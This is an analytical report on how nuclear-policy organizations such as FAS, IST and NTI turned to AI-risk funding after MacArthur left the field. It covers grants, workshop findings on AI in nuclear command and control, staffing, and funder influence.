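MacArthur's first $10 million of aligned grants went to eight organizations, none of them a nonproliferation organization. The foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists $2 million each for the AI Now Institute, Brookings and the London School of Economics. The AI Now grant is for work on national security. New America received $1 million for international talks on AI and related work on geopolitics. It also won a Consortium grant, so it has raised money from both sides. But New America is a large institution with many programs, and a small arms control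 group couldn't easily do the same.

The pooled fund then gave out its first $18 million. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* describes projects on public education about AI, journalism, and local communities' influence over AI standards. The fund still planned an open call, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

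MacArthur also has two AI programs of its own. One, a new Big Bet on jobs and the economy, will focus on young people in Chicago, according to MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity*. The other deals with AI oversight. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* lists AI, national security and geopolitics as one of that program's two subjects for exploratory grants, and this is the closest match for a former nuclear grantee. The program's director wrote in Sears's *Prioritizing Safety and Rights in AI Technology* that talk of an AI "arms race" with China benefits the companies that stand to profit from it. Arms control experts would have something to add to that argument. Neither program accepts unsolicited proposals, so MacArthur would have to approach former nuclear grantees itself.

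MacArthur's nuclear program ended in 2023 and its AI Big Bet began in 2025, but there is no evidence that the board moved the nuclear money into AI. MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* lists two other programs begun in 2024 and 2025, on local news and Native American self-determination. The foundation writes there that it "will not reinstate" programs that have ended, and that new work may be related to them but won't directly extend them. Nuclear organizations therefore probably can't count on MacArthur's funding returning.

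### Money for AI's effect on nuclear weapons

Most AI-risk money goes to making AI systems safer or better governed. A much smaller amount goes to work on how AI changes nuclear danger, for example by speeding up warnings of attack or helping one side find the other's submarines. Nuclear organizations can move into this narrower subject more easily because their staff already know the nuclear half.

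Much of the AI money comes from nuclear funders. In 2024, Longview began supporting work by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to receive warning and to decide on and order nuclear use (IST, *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy*, 2024). IST announced more money from Longview the next year, and its chief executive thanked Robichaud and Gentzel, who run Longview's nuclear fund (IST, *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, 2025). Neither announcement gives an amount. Carnegie Corporation's two AI grants also came from its nuclear program. One of them covers two years, so its annual value is half the total (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*).

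The sums that are public can be added up:

- Carnegie Corporation's two grants on AI come to $900,000.
- The Future of Life Institute's grant to the Federation of American Scientists is $1.5 million. Future of Life Institute's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025) describes it as also covering biotechnology, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity, so only part of it belongs here.
- The five grants on "technology in general" from Carnegie Corporation and the Consortium total $2.4 million, if all of them turn out to be mostly about AI.

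These grants total at most $4.8 million, less than 1 percent of what AI-risk funders gave in 2025 alone, and they run for longer than a year. The main unknown is how much Longview spends on this subject. Even if it spent a full year's nuclear budget of $10 million, the total would be about $15 million, or less than 3 percent of what AI-risk funders gave in 2025.

Nuclear organizations that want to replace MacArthur's $15 million a year therefore can't do it by studying AI and nuclear weapons alone. That funding is too small, and several of the funders are ones they would approach anyway. To reach the larger pool, they have to work on AI itself, as IST did with chip exports. International dialogue is another possibility. The Packard Foundation, a Humanity AI member, gave $450,000 over two years for meetings on AI safety between leading scientists from different countries, according to its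 *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, but the money went to an organization that specializes in AI.

### Money pledged but not yet given

Some of the largest sums in AI philanthropy are pledges that have yet to be fully paid out. Humanity AI has four years left to spend most of its $500 million. The OpenAI Foundation had announced about $130 million in grants by the summer of 2026, out of the $1 billion it planned to give to all causes that year.

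The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could give far more than both. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Anthropic filed to go public that month, which should eventually make the shares easier to sell. Longterm Wiki estimates that between $27 billion and $76 billion will reach causes favored by the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The estimate uses Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion and allows for some pledges going unfulfilled. I would not rely on either end of the range, because it is a machine-written guess about what several people will do with shares whose price may change a great deal.

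New fortunes from AI could raise the amount donors intend to give by $37 to $100 billion a year, according to Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy*. She expects much of the early money to go toward managing the arrival of advanced AI. Donors may give less than they intend, however, and while the announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites her essay, a fund that is raising money has reason to quote a high forecast. Still, some funders are already acting on similar expectations. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the charities GiveWell recommends, which mostly work on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects to have more money later.

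A small share of this money would transform the nuclear field. A foundation that spends 5 percent of its assets a year would need an endowment of $840 million to give $42 million annually, Toma's entire estimate for nuclear work. That endowment would equal 1 to 3 percent of the wiki's range for Anthropic money. The pledges don't commit the founders to funding work on nuclear weapons or AI, and organizations can't pay salaries with them until the money arrives.

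The Transformative AI Fund's managers think the field will soon be short of organizations that can hire people and run projects, rather than short of money, and they plan to help new ones start. Nonproliferation organizations already have staff, accountants and contacts in government, so if the managers are right, AI donors may seek out those willing to change what they work on.

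## What did organizations build with AI grants?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is the clearest case of an AI-risk funder paying an old nuclear organization to work on AI. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded FAS in November 1945. In September 2024, FAS announced a $1.5 million grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for an 18-month project on AI and global risk. Only about a third of the work it funded concerned nuclear weapons. FAS had started studying AI in nuclear command before the grant, with money from a nuclear funder.

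### FAS before the grant

FAS is best known for its Nuclear Information Project, which publishes estimates of how many warheads each country has. In June 2024, three months before FLI's grant, Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the project 36 months of funding to study nuclear command and control and AI. According to *Federation of American Scientists*, the foundation's list of its grants to FAS, outsiders struggled to work out how to reduce the dangers of AI in these systems because so little about them was public. FAS would therefore use open sources to investigate the command systems of nuclear-armed states, and train young analysts in the process.

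*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) is a long paper on the American nuclear command system, published in January. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, thanked Carnegie Corporation in it, not FLI. He explains that the system must ensure the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. The military is replacing many of the system's analog parts with digital ones, which are faster but easier to hack. Hays thinks AI could help commanders understand an attack sooner, and he wants the government to settle the rules on human control as part of the same upgrade.

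FAS already had a Global Risk program and had worked outside the nuclear field for years. Carnegie's list includes grants from 2004 onward for bringing biologists and security officials together. FLI therefore paid an existing program to study a broader version of a subject FAS already worked on.

### What FLI's money paid for

The table compares what the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) promised in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) with what it had delivered when the project closed on May 20, 2026.

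| Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|
| Workshops with experts and officials | Six roundtables, six briefings for policymakers and a press briefing |
| Research | Six reports on separate subjects, a synthesis and a briefing book |
| Policy sprints and fellows | None listed in the final account |
| A global summit in Washington in 2026 | A forum on Capitol Hill and a gala |

The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Converging Risks* (2026) summarizes the project but lists no policy sprints or fellows. FAS did run an AI safety fellowship from January to June 2025, which produced six memos, including one on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. But *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) credits the Aspen Institute as the partner and doesn't mention the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so FLI may not have paid for the fellowship.

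The summit became two smaller events, a gala at the International Spy Museum and a set of panel discussions for Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Gala* page, the panels took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what. In its press release, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named five award winners, all honored for work on AI: the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the campaigner Sneha Revanur, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. The politicians on the guest list were all members of Congress.

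The workshops and reports were the core of the project, and FAS delivered them, though it took 20 months from the announcement instead of 18. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) page gives dates for the first five reports:

- AI in NC3 (June 2025)
- AI in the military (December 2025)
- AI and biological risks (January 2026)
- artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work (January 2026)
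- AI and cyberattacks (January 2026)
- AI and nuclear risks (March 2026)
- *Converging Risks*, the synthesis (May 2026)

Two of the six reports on separate subjects are about nuclear weapons, and the two nuclear workshops drew about 90 of the project's roughly 300 participants. If FAS spent the same amount on each subject, about $500,000 of the grant went to nuclear work. That may be too high, since half of the second nuclear workshop was about what AI policy can learn from nuclear history, but nuclear questions probably came up in the military workshop too. Counting only this $500,000 instead of FLI's whole grant lowers the total for work on AI's effect on nuclear weapons from at most $4.8 million to about $3.8 million.

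Besides providing money, FLI organized the workshops with FAS, and an FLI employee wrote one of the three background papers for the cyber workshop, according to that workshop's report (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

The project's effects are harder to judge. FAS counts briefings and participants but doesn't claim that the project led to any policy decision. Senator Elissa Slotkin, whom FAS invited to the gala, had introduced a bill to ban the use of AI to launch a nuclear weapon, but FAS doesn't say its work prompted the bill. By the standards MacArthur's evaluators applied, the project would score well on activity and get no rating on outcomes, which is normal for a project that has just ended.

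### The first nuclear workshop

On February 27, 2025, 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations spent a day discussing AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The main conclusion of the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) was that the United States was becoming more interested in adding AI to NC3 but had no agreed way to judge which uses were safe. The federation's staff thought there was still time to fix this, because much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

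FAS also wrote that no government guidance existed, which was too strong. Hays cites the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law two months before the workshop. The act includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. But a general principle isn't enough for an engineer to decide whether to approve a particular piece of software, so FAS was right that the metrics were missing.

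The best argument in the report is about decision time. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and supporters of AI hope that faster analysis would leave more of that time for thinking. FAS objected that nobody had compared AI with other ways of gaining time, such as changes in doctrine. A president who had decided in advance never to launch on a warning alone would probably gain more time than any software could provide. Some participants also feared that AI would shorten the time instead, because a quick analysis encourages a quick decision. They noted considerable research showing that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to.

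Participants roughly agreed on which uses were riskiest. AI worried them less when there was good data to train it on and a person had time to check the result. They saw little danger in using it to schedule maintenance, and much more in using it for war planning, targeting or advice to leaders in a crisis, partly because there is very little real data on nuclear war.

FAS recommended setting criteria for approving AI in NC3 and giving it no authority to launch weapons. It also recommended comparing AI with simpler alternatives, training people to work with it and talking to other nuclear powers. Of the five major nuclear powers, all but Russia had already said that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they hadn't agreed on what that meant in practice. FAS suggested that countries start talks by agreeing on terminology.

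### The second nuclear workshop

More than 60 people came to the second workshop, on February 10, 2026, including Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican. They discussed what AI policymakers could learn from the nuclear age and whether AI could reduce nuclear danger.

A background paper by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), found serious limits in the popular comparison between weapons-usable material and computing power. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable as bomb fuel, and inspectors can work out from physics roughly how much of either a country would need for a bomb. Nobody can set a similar threshold for computer chips, because the danger of an AI system also depends on its data, design and training. Private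 companies make and own most of the chips, whereas only states have held nuclear material in weapons programs.

Panda was also doubtful about copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work toward disarmament. An AI treaty would need to offer something comparable to the countries that accept limits, which he called "a tall task".

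The participants also doubted that governments could create an AI version of the whole nonproliferation system, and preferred voluntary commitments, exchanges among allies and regular meetings of experts. Their doubt is more convincing because their experience of treaties and inspections is part of what they offer AI funders, so they had something to gain by exaggerating how well the nuclear model would transfer.

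On the second subject, participants divided the nuclear enterprise into eight functions: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. They wanted policymakers to judge AI separately in each function instead of being for or against "AI and nuclear" as a whole. The two workshops disagreed about early warning. The first classed it as a low-stakes area where older, rule-based AI already combines data from several sources. The second warned that using AI to combine this data could make an error more likely. They may have had different kinds of AI in mind, but it is strange to leave this unsettled, because a false warning is one of the most obvious ways a nuclear war could start by mistake.

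Participants raised two other mechanisms. If AI makes missiles and submarines easier to find, a country that fears losing them in an attack has a reason to use them first. A military could also adopt AI for something harmless, such as logistics, and gradually let it influence decisions. To prevent this, FAS proposed requiring new tests and approval for any move to a more sensitive function. One panelist defended slow diplomatic channels because the delay can give both sides a chance to calm down.

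These reports contain the views of invited experts and FAS's analysis. They are useful for identifying what could go wrong, but FAS ran no experiments, and the reports don't measure how likely any of these failures is.

### The synthesis and what came next

*Converging Risks* devotes much less space to nuclear weapons. In it, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it is leading to systems humans may not be able to control. FAS then analyzes risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, a formula from national security planning. It doesn't put numbers into the formula, and says the formula is useful for showing where governments can intervene.

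The recommendations cover testing AI models, securing them, controlling how institutions use them, favoring defenders over attackers, and preparing for failure, all of which depend on more expertise in government. None is specifically about nuclear weapons. Nuclear systems appear as one of several high-risk settings, and NC3 as an extreme example of how little room there can be for error. Because the project was meant to connect several subjects, the most prominent product of a grant to a nuclear organization is a general report on AI policy.

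After the project, the Federation of American Scientists published a reflection by a staff member who had started out in nuclear nonproliferation. The writer described seeing nuclear weapons as the main existential risk when the project began, but thinking more by the end about how AI makes several risks worse at once.

The next AI project at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) moved further from nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* runs from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027 and pays part-time fellows $5,000 each to develop policy ideas on the most advanced AI. Suggested themes include cybersecurity, computing power and the spread of AI models, but not nuclear weapons. FAS didn't name the funder in its call for applicants. In an undated job notice, *Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*, FAS also sought someone to run its AI safety work, including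 the fellowship.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced no successor to the FLI grant in its press releases from August 31 to November 10. Carnegie's funding lasts longer, with a 2024 grant for work on nuclear command running until mid-2027 and a separate $500,000 grant on tracking mobile launchers running a few months beyond that. For now, then, FAS's nuclear work on new technology depends on Carnegie, which funded it before FLI did.

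### IST's programs and who paid for them

IST has studied nuclear command for longer, and MacArthur paid for an early part of that work. In 2019, when IST was still called Technology for Global Security, it ran a workshop on the world's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems with the Nautilus Institute and the Preventive Defense Project. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* credits MacArthur with funding the workshop and proposes ways for the people who run these systems in different countries to cooperate. Philip Reiner, now IST's chief executive, co-wrote the report.

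In June 2021, Carnegie Corporation of New York gave IST 14 months of funding to study how technological change affects nuclear stability, including command and control, cyber vulnerabilities and how nuclear weapons could spread. IST was also to bring Silicon Valley engineers together with security officials. The grant ended around August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT set off the boom in AI funding.

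The US State Department's arms control bureau then sponsored research explicitly about AI. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in 2023, examined how AI in nuclear command could make crises less stable and considered confidence-building measures that governments might take. When Longview began supporting IST's AI and NC3 initiative in 2024, it was funding the next stage of a program that MacArthur, Carnegie and the State Department had helped build.

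Longview's money did allow the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) to do much more. IST held an event on the subject at an international summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. IST reports that in the spring of 2025 it brought more than 60 senior officials to Washington for an exercise on how AI in NC3 might affect deterrence, and that it published the results that October. It also published two introductions to the subject. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) covers the parts of the system that handle warning, advice to leaders and changes of target. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) is a technical primer on AI's role.

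Other money took IST into subjects that have little to do with nuclear weapons:

| IST project | Start or publication | Funder | Known amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop on the world's NC3 systems | 2019 | MacArthur | – |
| Technology and nuclear stability | 2021 | Carnegie Corporation | $200,000 |
| AI in NC3, with a focus on adversaries | 2023 | US State Department | – |
| Access to advanced AI models | 2024 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $400,000 |
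| AI and NC3 initiative | 2024 | Longview | – |
| Export controls on AI chips | 2025 | Good Ventures | $240,597 |
| Religious Voices and Responsible AI | 2025 | Future of Life Institute | probably $242,981 |
| AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator | 2025 | Carnegie Corporation | $400,000 |

A nuclear funder or an arms control office backed each of the five nuclear projects, assuming that Longview paid from its nuclear program. AI and technology funders paid for the other three, including one on what religious scholars and AI ethicists can contribute to the debate on AI. Nuclear money therefore paid for most of IST's nuclear work on AI, while the newer money led to programs that a nuclear organization would once have had little reason to run.

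The table leaves out flexible money, such as Craig Newmark's, which could have supported any of these projects. It also leaves out work whose funder is unclear, such as an Institute for Security and Technology project on how courts and regulators should weigh national security in antitrust cases against AI companies.

A 2025 exercise suggests why funders want organizations like this to work between AI companies and government. The chief executive's letter in the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a July meeting in the Rocky Mountains where leaders of AI companies and former senior officials worked through a crisis exercise. As IST's staff pushed AI tools further into the decisions, participants became more confused, "but not in the intended ways". People from the companies kept turning to the former officials for help understanding the technology.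 Participants in the second FAS workshop had similarly thought that policymakers didn't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, and that the people who built the models didn't understand nuclear operations.

### The *Bulletin* and NTI

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, received flexible money from MacArthur's Capstone. In October 2025 it announced a year-long series on AI with support from FLI. The Bulletin's *The AI Power Trip* (2025) describes the series' subject as how the people who develop AI are gaining control over government, information, energy and the arms industry. One early article was about a new US visa fee and its effect on the supply of AI researchers.

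The *Bulletin* already covered AI and other new technologies. The board that sets its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, includes experts on disruptive technologies as well as nuclear weapons. When the board moved the clock to 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025, it cited advances in such technologies along with nuclear stockpiles and climate change. FLI's grant paid for a named series within this existing coverage and, unlike MacArthur's Capstone grant, was project funding.

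NTI started FutureSafe, a program on AI and other emerging technologies. Its first publication, released in November 2025, grew out of discussions among NTI's scientific advisers (NTI 2025). They worried that fast commercial innovation could upset nuclear security while governments concentrated on replacing Cold War weapons. They also thought that keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions might be necessary but not enough. Like FAS, NTI chose a program broader than AI and nuclear weapons, as FutureSafe also covers biological threats.

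The many new programs overlap. Between June 2025 and March 2026, FAS, IST and NTI produced at least seven publications on nuclear command or closely related subjects, most of them largely about AI. Their funders included FLI, Carnegie Corporation and, most likely, Longview. The details of nuclear command systems are secret, so each new report by outsiders probably adds less than the last, although each of the seven has its own angle and policymakers may need to hear the same warning more than once. Carnegie's grant to FAS to study the command systems of other nuclear-armed states looks more useful, because both FAS workshop reports and Hays's paper are mainly about the United States.

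## Whom did organizations hire, retrain or lose?

Only one new job at FAS, IST and NTI definitely came from an AI-risk funder's grant, a part-time contract of at most six months. Organizations rarely publish which grant pays which salary, so the evidence for the other cases comes from job notices, staff biographies and grant texts, and in several cases the funder is a guess.

### New jobs at FAS

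FAS advertised that contract as *Senior Advisor, Artificial Intelligence & Global Risk*, for its project with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It advertised four other jobs involving AI: *Associate Director, Global Risk*; *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*; *Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*; and *Director, AI Policy*. For comparison, the table includes an ordinary nuclear job at FAS from June 2026, *Research and Program Associate, Nuclear Information Project*.

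| Job | Pay | Contract | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Advisor, AI & Global Risk | $115–150 an hour | Contractor, 15–25 hours a week, ending May 31, 2026 | 8 years or more |
| Associate Director, Global Risk | $115,000–145,000 | Full-time staff | 5 years or more |
| Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy | $110,000–135,000 | Full-time, one year | 6 years or more |
| Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy | $75,000–90,000 | Full-time, one year | 5 years or more |
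| Director, AI Policy | $175,000–215,000 | Full-time staff | – |
| Research and Program Associate, Nuclear Information Project | $62,000–68,000 | Full-time staff | 1–3 years |

The advisor would have cost between $45,000 and $97,500 for a full six months, or 3 to 7 percent of FLI's $1.5 million. Applicants needed to know about AI and cybersecurity, AI in the military, or the governance of advanced AI. FAS didn't ask for nuclear expertise, presumably because it already had enough. Andrew Reddie almost certainly took the job, since FAS lists him under nearly the same title. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Andrew W. Reddie*, he founded a research lab at Berkeley on technology and international security. He is also a fellow at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, two laboratories that work on US nuclear weapons.

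FLI probably paid for the associate director too, at least in part. FAS wanted someone to work on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology and military autonomy, three of the four subjects it named when it announced the grant. It would accept a specialist in any of a long list of risks, including asteroid impacts. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) announced that March that it had hired Yong-Bee Lim, whose doctorate is in biodefense. Lim also had experience in nuclear policy, having helped run a center on strategic weapons at the Council on Strategic Risks.

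The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used the grant mainly to bring in security experts who already worked across several technologies, and did not retrain its nuclear analysts in large numbers. In its final report, FAS thanked the four members of the Nuclear Information Project for their support but did not list them in the core team. Besides Lim, that team had seven members, four of whom worked in communications.

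Jon Wolfsthal, the project's main nuclear specialist, directed it for most of its duration. FAS had hired him before the grant to run a program combining nuclear policy with other emerging threats, according to *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*. At least one other staff member came from nonproliferation and learned about AI during the project.

The three AI policy jobs have even less to do with nuclear weapons. Both of the FAS manager notices mention nuclear weapons as one of several possible specialties or side projects, and neither names a funder. FAS may have advertised a single opening at two levels, since both jobs involve its AI safety fellowship. It is unclear who, if anyone, got the jobs.

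Most of the pay gap between the AI and nuclear jobs in the table is probably due to seniority. The AI manager's salary starts only $7,000 above the top of the nuclear range, and the job requires at least two more years of experience. The difference in contract length matters more. FAS gave no end date for the nuclear job, while both AI manager jobs last a year and continue only if there is funding. The nuclear job also depends on grants, which the associate has to help raise, but FAS expects that work to continue.

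### NTI and IST

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) hired one person who already knew both nuclear weapons and AI. Dimitri Kusnezov, who leads its FutureSafe program, is a theoretical nuclear physicist who taught at Yale. He was later chief scientist of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, and then the Energy Department's deputy under secretary for AI and technology. NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe* describes his career but names no funder, so it is unclear from that document whether an AI grant pays for his job. Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive, had worked with him at the Energy Department. NTI could recruit someone this senior because it had those connections, and a small arms-control group probably couldn't.

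IST relied on nuclear specialists already close to it. Sylvia Mishra, its director of nuclear policy, co-wrote its introductions to AI in nuclear command. Sahil Shah, who leads its new training program, had worked with IST for over a decade. He was an adjunct adviser when the program opened in February 2026 and a senior fellow by April, so the grant may have turned a part-time role into a more substantial one.

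### The Accelerator

Shah's program, the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, is the clearest attempt to teach nuclear professionals about AI. In December 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York gave IST 24 months of funding to train 25 to 30 mid-career people a year. It argued that most nuclear experts in universities and civil society don't understand AI well enough to judge how it will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control. Fellows would attend bootcamps in Silicon Valley and develop research projects with mentors from both fields.

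IST changed the design slightly when it invited applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) offers:

- a five-day bootcamp in the San Francisco Bay Area, with all costs paid, where fellows meet AI researchers and watch demonstrations of AI systems and of ways to test them
- monthly online seminars
- "policy labs", in which small groups produce tools or proposals on subjects such as early warning and verification
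- briefings for decision-makers

The first group runs from March to December 2026, and its members keep their jobs throughout. IST told applicants that the program was "not a research fellowship", so group projects apparently replaced the mentored research. Group projects suit busy officials but are less likely to produce people who can write independently about AI and nuclear weapons.

More than 100 people applied for the first group, and IST chose 26. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists their employers, which fall into these groups:

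- the US armed forces and the Pentagon: 8, including 4 from the Joint Staff
- civilian US agencies, such as the Energy and State Departments: 6
- nuclear weapons laboratories, a weapons plant and a defense research institute: 6
- NATO and the United Nations: 2
- nonprofits and funders: 3, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, NTI and Longview
- universities: 1

Carnegie Corporation had justified the grant by pointing to experts in universities and civil society, but only four of the 26 people chosen come from either. IST's first selection criterion was closeness to decision-making, and some of the people it chose brief generals on nuclear options. If the aim is to influence how the military uses AI, this is a better group than 26 think-tank analysts. It does little for nonproliferation organizations that want their own staff to understand AI, because only NTI and the Union of Concerned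 Scientists, a science advocacy group, got a place.

The Accelerator costs little per fellow. Carnegie's $400,000 will cover 50 to 60 fellows if IST fills both years, or $6,700 to $8,000 each. The salary alone that FAS offered its AI safety manager would pay for 9 to 13 fellows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers $18,000 to $24,000 per person in stipends alone for three months of full-time work, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

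The main reason for the difference is that the Accelerator's fellows stay on their employers' payrolls, so the US government in effect pays much of the cost. The fellows also get much less training. The first group's bootcamp adds up to 130 working days, a little over half of what one full-time employee works in a year. A new analyst would spend the whole year writing, briefing Congress and answering reporters' questions. Most fellows will return to their regular jobs, where they may ask better questions when a contractor offers them an AI tool. It is hard to measure whether they do, and the first group is only now finishing.

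Carnegie Corporation of New York still funds ordinary nuclear training as well as AI training. When it announced the Accelerator grant, it also awarded $320,000 to the Scoville fellowship and $300,000 to Dartmouth College, which will teach new scholars to model the effects of nuclear weapons. Together, these two grants are larger than the Accelerator's.

### Who left?

No one has properly tested Toma's 2022 prediction of a brain drain. She made it with great confidence, but the same paper lists "Will experts move to different fields?" as a key uncertainty. The two are consistent only if she expected experts to retire or lose their jobs without finding other work.

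Nobody seems to have counted the departures. The closest thing to evidence is the evaluation of MacArthur's Capstone grants, in which only a few grantees said that newly arrived women and people of color left first, and the evaluators gave no numbers. They interviewed people at organizations still receiving MacArthur's money, so they probably heard less about groups that had already shrunk.

Working conditions were driving people out of the field well before MacArthur left. In N Square's *Greater Than*, nuclear professionals, particularly newer ones, said many of their peers had left because of elitism, competition, a lack of diversity and poor work-life balance. N Square had been hearing such comments for five years. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluation of the Capstone also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. Some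 of the people Toma expected to lose would therefore have left even if MacArthur's money had been replaced.

The recorded departures involve senior people, and none clearly resulted from the loss of nuclear funding. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), left in June 2025. According to NTI's *NTI Board of Directors Announces 2025 Leadership Transition*, she was starting a company with her son to use AI to reduce nuclear risk. NTI's *Statement by the EASLG* describes the company, Triastron, as building technology to prevent nuclear war. A count of nonprofit staff would record her departure as a loss to the nuclear field, although she still works on nuclear risk.

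The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has lost both leaders of its AI project. In January 2026, it still named Wolfsthal as the project's director, but by the final report in May he had left and Lim was in charge. Lim has since left too, and FAS's *Yong-Bee Lim* calls him a former associate director. FAS gives no reason for either departure, though the approaching end of FLI's grant may have contributed. The contacts the two made over 18 months of workshops are now less useful to FAS.

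Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. American nonprofits report their number of employees in their annual tax filings, so a researcher could compare 2021 with 2025 to see whether the ten organizations that received MacArthur's Preserve grants had shrunk. Finding out where people went, and how many of them now work on AI, would require following individual careers, perhaps starting with former Scoville fellows.

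### Grantmakers who changed jobs

Carl Robichaud worked on arms control at think tanks, led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade, and had moved to Longview Philanthropy by June 2022. Emma Belcher went from MacArthur to Ploughshares in 2020. Both stayed in nuclear philanthropy. Matthew Gentzel moved into the field from AI policy work, including at OpenAI. According to Longview, he had also been an analyst in a Pentagon group on innovation.

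Longview's nuclear fund gives particular attention to AI, and Gentzel, one of its two managers, used to work on AI. It is unclear from his résumé whether his background influenced the fund's grants or Longview hired him because it already wanted to fund that subject.

Robichaud's move is slightly more informative, because it allows a comparison of Carnegie Corporation before and after he left. Toma wrote in 2022 that much of the money for emerging technologies came from Carnegie and Open Philanthropy, so Carnegie was already supporting this kind of work around the time Robichaud ran its nuclear grants. He may have started Carnegie's interest, but it continued without him, and Carnegie issued its technology call in 2025, long after he had gone.

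Program officers influence which nuclear proposals get money, but they usually have much less say over how much a foundation spends on nuclear issues. MacArthur's board ended its program after Belcher had left, and Longview's donors make the final decision on most of its grants. Personal connections can still help an organization raise money. For instance, groups that Robichaud had funded at Carnegie had a contact who knew their work when he joined Longview.

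Jaime Yassif moved from a funder, Open Philanthropy, to a grantee, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). At Open Philanthropy she managed $40 million in grants on biosecurity and pandemics, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. She now leads NTI's biology team, which handles FutureSafe's work on AI and biological threats. She presumably knows better than most nuclear experts how Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and the largest AI-risk funder, chooses its grants. That would help NTI apply for money, but it isn't evidence that Coefficient funds FutureSafe.

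## How much say do funders have over the work?

Funders of nuclear policy work rarely tell researchers what to conclude. They mostly influence the work earlier, by choosing which subjects and organizations to fund. The best evidence is *No such thing as a free donation* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022), a study of how arms makers and governments fund think tanks. Only some of its findings apply to foundations and AI donors, because their interests are different.

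### What Egeland and Pelopidas found

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, of Sciences Po in Paris, took the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks from a 2017 ranking, which came to 53 because the lists overlapped. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that works only on corruption. They then searched the donor lists of the other 45 for companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons and for 39 governments whose security policy relies on nuclear deterrence, including every NATO member.

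They report that all 45 had at least one such donor. Companies gave to 58 percent of the think tanks, governments gave to 91 percent, and 56 percent took money from both. Those percentages imply that only 42 had such a donor. The other three may be institutes that belong to governments and list no donations. The company money is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the government money, because the government figure counts a grant from Norway's foreign ministry the same as one from the Pentagon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 nuclear weapons contractors in a single year.

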